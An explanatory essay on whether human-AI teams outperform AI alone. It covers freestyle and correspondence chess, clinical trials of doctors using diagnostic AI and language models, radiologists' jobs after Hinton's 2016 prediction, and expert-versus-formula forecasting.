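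The eighth quarter-finalist was an anonymous team called ZackS, which won the tournament. Its members turned out to be two amateurs with three computers, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, whose chess ratings were 1685 and 1398, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported. On the usual scale, 1500 is average and 2500 is world class. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, gives the standard formula for the share of points that a player with a rating lead of d should score:

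expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Playing without a computer, someone rated 1685 could expect about one point from 110 games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone", and also to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Playing with an engine seems to be a separate skill. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) cites a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that found no correspondence between people's results in ordinary tournaments and their results as centaurs. But one surprising victory is weak evidence for a general rule, especially when the only sign that the winners had a better process was that they won.

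The tournament was the first of eight in the PAL/CSS series, which ran until 2008. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that the results over those years favoured the centaurs, despite some spectacular successes by machines. In 2007, for example, the engine Rybka, running on 32 processors without human help, won a qualifying tournament (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). The same machine came sixth in the final. The winners were Vasik Rajlich, who had written Rybka, and his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the openings (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

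### What the people did

The people in these teams chose openings, compared engines and decided where the engines should search more deeply. They seldom tried to calculate better than the engines.

Much of this work happened before the game. An engine playing by itself takes its first moves from a stored opening book, which makes it predictable. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, a leading freestyle player from the Philippines, prepared to face one of these engines. Another entrant had already beaten it in an opening called the French Defence, and Alcala chose a line of the same opening that gave better winning chances against engines.

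Players ran several engines side by side during a game, because one engine could take a long time to find a move that another found quickly. In a 2014 example from Nickel, Black had a winning queen move that several engines scored as a draw. In later tests on the same computer, Stockfish found the move in about three minutes and Komodo in about seven, while Houdini took 80 minutes to favor it even slightly. Black trusted the engines that scored the position as level and missed the win, but the opponent noticed it in Komodo's analysis.

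People also decided how long to spend on each move, and used their knowledge of chess strategy to choose between moves the engines scored as equal. But they lost time operating the engines and sometimes entered the wrong move. An engine playing alone could reply at once and keep searching during its opponent's turn.

A program could compare engines and search further where they disagree, so some of the centaurs' advantage may have come from having several engines. To measure what the people added, the organisers would have needed to compare the centaurs with an automatic system that combined the same engines on the same hardware.

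### Were the centaurs' moves better?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, judged the quality of the moves instead of the results. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments with 849 by engines in computer-only events from the same years. Each performance contains at least 100 moves. Regan had first evaluated the moves with Rybka, but many of the teams had played with Rybka, which could have made their moves look better than they were. The new version used Stockfish 4, released in 2013.

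The two groups were almost the same size, so if they had been equally good, each would have supplied about half of the best performances. Ranked by the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice, freestyle entrants supplied 8 of the top 10 performances, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by average error per move, they supplied slightly less than half of the best performances.

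The measures can disagree because the first counts how often a player departs from Stockfish's choice, and the second also counts how much each departure costs. Chess players express that cost in pawns. In this invented example, the team matches Stockfish more often but makes worse moves when it differs:

| | Moves matching Stockfish | Cost of each other move | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 70 of 100 | 0.10 pawns | 0.03 pawns |
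| Engine alone | 60 of 100 | 0.05 pawns | 0.02 pawns |

The teams' method may have helped them on the first measure. A team that compares several engines tends to play moves the engines agree on, and another engine is likely to choose those moves too.

On the second measure, the engines had more time. Regan traces their good error scores to a series of engine matches called CEGT, which allowed two hours for the first 40 moves. PAL/CSS players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. The freestyle group also included some engines that played unaided. So the study is consistent with the tournament results, in which centaurs usually came first, but it doesn't show that centaurs in general made smaller mistakes than engines.

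### When did the lead end?

The economist Tyler Cowen discussed freestyle chess at length in the 2013 book *Average is Over* and applied its lessons to work. Cowen thought that people who could see where programs gave different answers, and have them analyze the problem further, would have something to add for a long time, and that those who expected all jobs to disappear were overlooking this.

The book also raised the possibility that engines would soon become too good for a person to help. That November, Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on Cowen's blog, suggested that this might already have happened. Players debating the question on an internet forum gave answers that depended on the time available. In games lasting a minute or less, people had added nothing for some time. At 90 minutes a game, the best centaurs had been stronger than engines around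 2008, but some players thought they no longer were. With a day for each move, people still helped.

Cowen reasoned that as engines improve, a person must look deeper to find serious disagreements between them and has more trouble knowing which engine to trust. (A better engine is also right more often, so the person has more chances to overrule a correct move.) Cowen expected the same in other work. Someone might spend 13 years correcting a program that reads medical scans, taking longer each year to improve on its readings, until they can no longer improve on them at all.

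Chow (2010) had noticed the trend earlier, writing in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, a reply to Kasparov's essay, that "the amount that the human can contribute keeps shrinking".

In the Freestyle Battle, a tournament in early 2014, the 30 entrants could play as centaurs (human-computer teams) or let an engine play alone. Games were played at 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. Nickel, who directed the tournament, reported the results of the 96 games between centaurs and engines in the first 18 of 29 rounds.

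| Centaurs against | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All engines | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The centaurs were ahead, but they played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. At those rates, an equal split of colours would have given them about 54%, a lead of some 30 rating points, which could be luck.

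They also gained nothing against Cryptic, a private engine running on unusually powerful computers. That comparison mattered most for a player deciding whether to take part at all, because Cryptic was one of the best machines available. However, a centaur team won the tournament with 20.5 points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

In the Ultimate Challenge of 2017, another freestyle tournament, an engine came first and the best centaur came third. One tournament can't prove that engines had overtaken centaurs, and there was little chance to repeat the test. Ozymandias (2019), a freestyle player who wrote a short history of the game, lists no sponsored tournament after the Ultimate Challenge.

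Human-computer teams' lead at this speed was therefore clear until about 2008, doubtful by 2014 and probably gone by 2017. Engines had overtaken the best human players sometime between 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and 2004, after which he thought human-machine matches held little interest. If these dates are right, people could still improve the play of engines stronger than themselves for roughly 10 to 20 years.

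The essayist Gwern Branwen gives a shorter estimate, writing that the centaur era in chess "lasted barely a decade" and would have been shorter if researchers had kept working seriously on computer chess (comment reposted on the forum LessWrong by avturchin, 2018, in *Gwern about centaurs*). For the board game Go, Gwern's estimate was a year at best. Gwern called it "very irresponsible" of Kasparov and Cowen to have encouraged complacency about technological unemployment because, in Gwern's view, engines were obviously going to keep improving.

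A decade is a fair estimate of how long human-computer teams stayed ahead, counting from the first freestyle tournament. The charge of complacency is less fair to Cowen, who warned that the lead might end when it was still unclear whether it already had. The charge better fits people who kept repeating Kasparov's formula without giving its date. The World Economic Forum was still quoting the formula in 2020.

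### Correspondence chess, the slowest case

If people can still improve on an engine anywhere in chess, it should be in correspondence games, where players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines in most of its events, including the world championship.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd championship, gives an example of how a person could help, from a game played before the newest engines arrived. Engines of the time gave the highest score to castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but the opponent could have blocked that endgame and drawn. Edwards instead found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, although the win was too far ahead for the engines' search to reach.

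Engines that use neural networks then made it much harder to win in this way. Edwards won the title on a tie-break in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from a clerical error. The other, according to The Spectator, was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games.

In another game from that final, Edwards spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make the opponent advance a single pawn. The next step of the plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. Edwards tried something else, and the game was a draw.

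Edwards denies that the best computers simply won the championship. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023), he says that his new opening ideas and long manoeuvres were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He may well be right about where the ideas came from, but his results don't show that the ideas won him any games.

The table gives the share of draws in six world championship finals. The first three figures come from *Correspondence Chess* (Nickel, 2015) and the fourth from a forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. The last two come from the ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025; Tani, 2026).

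| Final | Started | Games finished when reported | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26th | 2010 | 135 | 81.5% |
| 27th | 2011 | 136 | 88.2% |
| 28th | 2013 | 121 | 90.1% |
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 92.6% |
| 34th | 2024 | about 57 | 100% |

Wins through better play were even rarer in the 32nd and 33rd finals than the figures suggest. In the 32nd, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and 97% of the games not involving that player were draws. In the 33rd, all ten wins followed the death of a competitor, the former champion A.S. Dronov. The other 126 games were all draws, and ten players shared the title.

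Such a high draw rate shows that there is little room to win, but it doesn't measure what the person adds. The engines may do everything that matters, or both players may improve on their engines by amounts that cancel out. To find out, the ICCF would have to let some engines play in a final without people. People would still be useful if those engines lost a few games, but would be adding nothing that affected the results if the engines drew every game too.

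The high number of draws limits how much better one centaur can be than another. In *Not all draws are the same*, Nickel (2025) puts the draw rate at around 98% in many tournaments. A player who drew 98% of games and won the rest would score 51%, a lead of about seven rating points. Kasparov credited two amateurs' 2005 victory over grandmasters to a better process, but a better process hardly ever wins a game among today's top correspondence players.

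Finer scoring might reveal differences that draws hide. In November 2025, a tournament began on the ICCF's server to test a tie-break system in which a player who draws with more pieces or pawns left can get three points to the opponent's one. But all 13 competitors can use engines, so the tournament will compare human-computer teams with one another, not with engines alone.

### Could a person still help a much stronger engine?

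A simulation by Shoresh and Loewenstein gives some reason to think so. They teamed two chess programs, Maia and Leela, against a third, Stockfish. Maia, trained only on human games, plays like a strong amateur rated about 1900, and Leela learned by playing against itself. The team played any move the two agreed on, and when they disagreed, a "manager" picked one of their moves.

In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Each arrangement played 1,000 games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

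| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine | 0.50 |
| Team managed by a program trained on the pair's results | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" | 0.80 |

All three managers achieved synergy. The trained program did better than the chess engine, although nobody had taught it the rules of chess or shown it the moves it was choosing between. It had learned which partner tended to do better in which positions. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the engine misjudged some moves because it evaluated them as if a player of its own strength would play the moves that followed.

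The oracle estimates what perfect choices could achieve. It simulates the rest of the game after each move, using the actual opponent's replies, which no real player could do.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions. Even with the strongest version, the oracle showed considerable potential for synergy, mostly in a small number of important positions. The other two managers achieved synergy only with the weakest of the three. In the knee study, the potential for synergy was also large, but the team achieved none.

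This is evidence that a weaker player can contribute something to a much stronger one, but not that anyone can identify that contribution or that it has to come from a human. An oracle that chose between two different engines would also gain from their disagreements, and Shoresh and Loewenstein don't report that comparison. In the first experiment, the chess engine at its strongest setting would have scored 0.94 by playing the games itself. Using it to choose between two weaker players' moves produced synergy but wasted most of its strength.

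No people took part, and real human-computer teams could do more than choose between two moves. On the other hand, Leela played without searching ahead, so even its strongest version was probably much weaker than the engines that correspondence players use.

### How much is chess like other work?

One reader of Gwern's comment objected that nobody can easily generalise from games like chess, with limited options and full information, to everything people do. Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen should then not have done so either, "back when the generalization was one they liked". This is a good reply, because the objection counts against using chess as a reassurance as much as against using it as a warning.

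But chess differs from most work in two important ways. Both players can see the whole board, so apart from the opponent's habits, a person almost never has information that the engine lacks, as a doctor might after examining a patient. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear result, which let developers train engines on millions of practice games, something they can't do for a job like running a school.

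These differences may protect people for less time than they seem to. Kasparov noted in 2010 that hidden cards and bluffing might seem to keep poker safe from computers, but that programs were already improving against strong players. New Savanna (2022), a blog, criticised Cowen for generalising too far from freestyle chess. It argued that language is much less neatly defined than a board game and that computers still understood it less well than six-year-olds, but this argument was a poor guide to the next few years.

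In other respects, chess suited human-computer teams unusually well. The human players volunteered, learned quickly whether they had won, and could take days over a move in correspondence games. A claims assessor who has two minutes to check an AI's decision is more like a player in a fast game, the form of chess in which people stopped being useful first.

Chess players could also ignore the cost of their time. According to The Spectator, Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win a single game, which ended in a draw. An employer would have stopped paying for those hours long before the person had nothing left to add.

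## Do doctors working with AI outperform AI alone?

In most studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors with AI did better than doctors without it but worse than the AI. Studies without that test can't show whether doctors working with AI outperform it. Medicine looks like a better place than chess to find such synergy because doctors, unlike chess players, often have information that the machine lacks.

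### What radiologists did with a prediction

Two of the economists behind the fact-checking experiment described earlier also ran a study of radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients under four conditions. They saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three.

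The AI was a 2019 image-reading program trained on about 250,000 X-rays. It estimated the probability of each abnormality but had no access to the clinical history. The researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer. An expert consensus is less certain than a biopsy, so a radiologist who disagreed with it could occasionally have been right.

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Having the clinical history cut their average error by 4%, so they were using information that the AI lacked.

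Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. In their best-fitting model,

log-odds of final estimate = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × log-odds of own estimate

If the two sources were independent, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply those odds by 16. The right answer is then 4 to 1, or 80%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 38%.

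Giving the AI too little weight only wastes some of its help. The double counting described earlier made that help harmful in some cases, because the AI's prediction and the radiologists' own judgement came from the same image.

For example, suppose an abnormality affects 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a shadow and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. The AI's figure already takes the shadow into account, so it gives the radiologist a reason to lower their estimate. A radiologist who treats the figure as independent evidence will instead raise their estimate, because 30% is three times the usual rate and seems to confirm the shadow.

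In the experiment, the AI's predictions improved radiologists' performance when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and worsened it when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, and neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted which ones.

Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they had the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the cases. The AI alone did better than radiologists who had its help when it was confident that nothing was wrong, but radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain. Even if missing a disease is extremely harmful, the best division gives radiologists only about half of the cases, and they read most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers estimate that the most accurate division would lead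 to better decisions than having radiologists read everything, and would save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs.

That would be synergy, though it was calculated from the experiment's data, not observed in a hospital that works this way. It also depends on how good the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues explain that privacy law and practical obstacles make it hard to train an AI on clinical histories. A newer model that can read both the X-ray and the doctor's notes would remove part of the radiologists' advantage.

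### Chatbots and difficult diagnoses

Large language models can already read notes, and doctors can question them in ordinary language. The best-known trial of doctors using one took place in late 2023 and was reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Expert graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

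The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the comparison between the two groups of doctors rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. It also notes that the trial did not test why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

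GPT-4 is now several generations old. In later trials, doctors now usually benefit from using the AI, but they still tend to score below the AI alone.

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google model specialised in diagnosis, on 302 hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the cases from the GPT-4 trial with a more structured way of working. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 in France on complex kidney cases with 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 Chinese orthopaedic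 doctors diagnosed 40 rare diseases before and after seeing an AI's answers.

| Study | AI | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues | AMIE | 34% | 52% | 59% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| Li and colleagues (senior doctors) | General-purpose chatbot | 59% | 83% | 90% |

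The rows use different scoring, so comparisons across rows mean little. AMIE's score, for example, is the share of cases in which a list of up to ten diagnoses included the right one. The last study is weaker evidence of augmentation than the others because the doctors saw the same cases twice on the same day and may have improved partly by reconsidering them.

None of the five studies found synergy. In the AMIE study, doctors using AMIE did worse than AMIE alone, even though they could see the images and tables in each case report and AMIE received only the main text. After consulting AMIE, they added the correct diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and dropped it in 11.

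In 178 responses in the kidney trial, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctor accepted the correction in 85 of them and kept a wrong answer in the other 93, where the AI alone would have been right. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a bad suggestion.

Bentegeac and colleagues attribute this to doctors not taking good advice, and they suggest better interfaces and training. There may be room to improve, but doctors who accepted every suggestion would only match GPT-5.

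### Would a better way of working close the gap?

The trial by Everett and colleagues gives some reason to think that how doctors and AI work together matters. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then described where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second.

Everett and colleagues reused the earlier trial's cases and scoring scheme, so the two trials can be roughly compared. Doctors without AI scored almost the same in both, at 74% and 75%, while doctors with AI scored 6 to 9 points higher in the second. The procedure probably explains some of that difference, although the doctors in the second trial had also had another year to get used to chatbots.

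The AI alone still had the highest average, 87% (the abstract gives 90%). But its score came from only 30 responses, and the difference from the score of doctors who used it was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore compatible with a tie or a small advantage for either side.

Its transcripts also showed a problem for any team that relies on two independent opinions. When doctors went first, they pasted their answers into the chat with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the researchers saw signs that its analysis was biased towards them anyway. If so, the AI would have repeated some of the doctors' mistakes, which makes their errors more correlated and a second opinion less useful.

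A trial from April 2026 tested a much newer model on decisions about treatment as well as diagnosis. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025, since updated), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated more than 4,000 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. Then 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked.

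Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. Many doctors barely used the AI, and those who did consult it averaged fewer than two rounds of messages per case. Sending more messages was not associated with better plans. The transcripts contained many good recommendations that the doctors left out of their plans.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that if the doctors had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, the merged plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's advice. This is the best evidence in these trials that doctors still know useful things that a recent model leaves out.

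This is weaker evidence that the doctors could use this knowledge to beat the best AI. The comparison is with GPT-5.4 as the doctors used it, and a model with a better prompt might have left out less. The scoring also favours completeness. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, so a longer plan could score much better, and the specialists did not count the cost of unnecessary tests. A second AI can also fill gaps. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, as long as a strong model gave the final answer.

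Synergy does occur in medicine when the AI is no better than the doctor. It occurred in three of the seven clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues examined, including both that used a real AI system. In the spinal fracture study, the orthopaedists and the AI were about equally accurate. The orthopaedists disagreed with the AI 97 times and settled on the right answer in 83 of those cases. With a much better AI, the same doctors might get results more like those of the kidney trial.

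### How much does "AI alone" leave out?

In most of these trials, a doctor had already interviewed and examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them up before the AI worked on the case alone. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn that their result does not justify diagnosis without a doctor. A model that reaches the right conclusion from a good summary might do worse with a patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

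The trials therefore test one task in a doctor's work. If the AI does that task better alone, a hospital might still need someone to collect the information, just as the technician in the repair example was still needed for the last step. The AI would depend on that person's work to make a diagnosis, even though the person would not improve the diagnosis itself.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* describes MIRA, an AI agent that works within electronic health records. It diagnosed nearly 88% of cases correctly, compared with 78% for a panel of doctors. In a second study, another AI system, AMIE, matched or outperformed 21 primary care doctors across 100 simulated cases, each with several visits. Both studies compare AI with doctors, so they don't show how well doctors and AI would have done together.

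Other results are less favorable to AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that 21 general-purpose models, tested during 2025 on 29 standard cases, often failed to list the right possible diagnoses. In the study by Wu and colleagues, advice from AI models could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

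Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine. The models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the doctors more experienced. Many of the models it covers are now obsolete, so the proportion is probably out of date. The effect of realism is harder to dismiss, because most of the trials in the table used written cases.

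Errors by the AI do not establish that a doctor would catch them without spoiling even more of its good advice.

### Trials that cannot show synergy

The largest trial of AI in medical imaging had no group screened by AI alone. Its full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cover about 106,000 women screened for breast cancer in Sweden. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. For the other half, an AI program estimated the risk of cancer from each image, and that estimate determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

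Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and gave no more false alarms. Some of the additional cancers might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, so it is also important to check how many women develop cancer between screenings. That number was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is strong evidence of augmentation, and it comes from real patients rather than written cases. AI also saved a lot of labour, cutting radiologists' reading workload by 44% in the interim results. When two radiologists read every case, 100 women require 200 readings, and a 44% cut leaves about 112. By a rough calculation, one radiologist was enough for about 88 of the women.

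But the trial cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the program. If the AI alone would have found 76% of the cancers with the same number of false alarms, the radiologists added something and the team achieved synergy. If it would have found 84%, the radiologists made the results worse. To find out, the researchers would need to know which women the AI alone would have called back and which of those women had cancer. An ethics committee might well refuse a trial in which no radiologist looks at the images, but researchers could estimate the answer by running the program on past mammograms.

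This saving also matters for the labour claim, because if each woman's screening takes 44% less of radiologists' reading time, the number of mammograms would have to rise by 79% to keep radiologists equally busy with screening. Cheaper reading would not raise that number much, since screening programmes invite women of certain ages and the number therefore depends mainly on the population and on government policy. Radiologists would have to spend the freed time on other work, which is plentiful at present.

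Several recent studies have also compared doctors with and without language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a companion to the 2023 trial, 92 doctors decided what to do for patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI help during the consultation raised the share of correct diagnoses from 62% to 75%.

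In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions before and after seeing answers from an AI assistant called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and abandoned 23 of their 521 right ones.

### What happens in routine use

The relationship between doctors and an AI can change over months of use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists, across more than 100,000 scans, while their hospital system introduced a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs.

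The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the program flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the program, or they may have become less inclined to check. We can't tell which from the agreement rates, because they don't show who was right. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is too crude a measure to reveal a modest change in accuracy.

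Either way, the radiologists had less room to improve on the program by the second year, because they could remove a false alarm only by rejecting it. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, and others accepted nearly all of them.

The number of scans grew by 16%, while the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. If both figures cover the same scans, roughly 40% fewer radiologists were reading them in a typical month (1.16 ÷ 2 = 0.58). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do not claim that anyone lost a job, and the radiologists who stopped reading these scans may have moved to other kinds.

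### Do doctors lose skill?

A 2025 Polish study raised the possibility that using AI makes doctors worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four centres that had introduced an AI program to point out polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The 19 doctors, all experienced, then used the program on some days and not on others.

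The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI program was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. They may have come to rely on the program's prompts and searched less attentively without them.

The study was observational, with no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The doctors were busier in the later period, when they did 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. The patients may also have differed, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

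The detection rate with AI supports this objection: in the later period it was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months before. The program was presumably not making them worse while it was switched on, so busier schedules or healthier patients could account for part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less attentive, which would be easier to reverse.

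The same figures show how a study can overstate the benefit of adding AI. A study of only the later period would find that detection rose from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it. If AI had caused the fall in the doctors' unaided performance, part of that gain would come from comparing the team with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

The team would also do worse if doctors lost skill. Suppose an AI is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor corrects 80% of its errors but wrongly changes 10% of its right answers. The doctor fixes 120 cases and spoils 85, so the team gets 885 right. Years later, the AI is the same, but the doctor is out of practice and corrects only half of its errors. The doctor now fixes 75 cases and still spoils 85, so the team gets 840 right, 10 fewer than the AI alone.

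Dividing the cases, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend, could make this better or worse. Radiologists would get plenty of practice on hard cases without AI, but they would see few of the easy, normal images from which beginners learn what normal looks like. Hospitals could set aside some cases for doctors to practice on without AI, but the results on those cases would be worse.

### Hinton's prediction and radiologists' jobs

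In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that "we should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than them within five years.

Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, and that the share of unfilled radiology jobs was the highest ever. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by roughly 36% over the same decade, so their pay rose by about 9% after inflation.

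Hinton's remark was partly right about AI's performance, at least on narrow tasks, though people often cite the continued demand for radiologists as proof that he was wrong about AI. The program in the chest X-ray experiment dates from 2019, within Hinton's five years, and was more accurate than most of the radiologists on the abnormalities tested. He wrongly assumed that demand for radiologists would fall as a result. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that the remark had been too broad and that he had meant only reading images.

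One reason is that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which it took up 36% of radiologists' time. If AI took over all the reading, the number of patients would have to grow by 56% to keep radiologists equally busy (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56). But for most of the past decade AI took over only a small part of it, because each program typically looked for a few conditions in one kind of scan.

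Demand for scans was also growing as the population aged. AI removed little work per scan, so even moderate growth increased the need for radiologists. Faster reading may have led doctors to order more scans, which would support the labour claim, but the rise in scans alone doesn't show how much was due to faster reading rather than ageing.

The law protects radiologists as well. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools American regulators approve for clinical decisions usually support a doctor rather than act alone. A hospital that let a program read scans by itself would also have no radiologist to share the blame for the program's mistakes. Such caution is reasonable while nobody knows how an AI will behave with unusual patients. But, as with the certified aircraft mechanics, a legal requirement for a signature doesn't show that the signer improves the result.

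Of these explanations, the narrow scope of the programs and the growth in scans probably mattered most in the first years after 2016. Regulation mattered less then because few programs could have replaced a radiologist even if the law had allowed it. It will matter more as AI does more of the reading. The Swedish trial suggests that AI can save a lot of labour even when a radiologist still looks at every image.

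A doctor who ignored Hinton and began to specialise in radiology in 2016 would have finished around 2021 and found plenty of work. A doctor who begins in 2026 will finish around 2031 and may then work for 30 years. That doctor's prospects depend on how much of the reading, and of the rest of the job, AI has taken over by then, and on whether the number of scans has grown faster.

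## Do people still improve machine forecasts?

Forecasting is a good field in which to look for synergy because researchers can check forecasts against definite outcomes, such as who won an election. X-ray readings are harder to check, because even a panel of specialists can be wrong.

### Experts against formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl, who also gave the broken-leg example, asked whether experts or formulas make better predictions from the same facts. A psychologist might judge from a patient's test scores and history whether the patient will recover, or someone could put the same facts into a formula. About 20 studies had already compared the two methods. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well in every one.

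*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a later meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), covered 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and experts in only 6% to 16%. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes another review, which also covered finance and forensics and found a small but consistent lead for formulas of 0.12 standard deviations.

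This is strong evidence against relying on experts' unaided judgement, but weaker evidence about experts who use a formula, because the studies compared experts with formulas. Meehl also compared people and formulas that had the same facts, which leaves out cases where the person knows something the formula doesn't, such as the broken leg.

Several researchers have concluded that people should choose which facts matter and a formula should combine them. Under this arrangement, a nurse who notices that a patient has stopped eating improves the prediction, even though the formula determines how much that observation counts.

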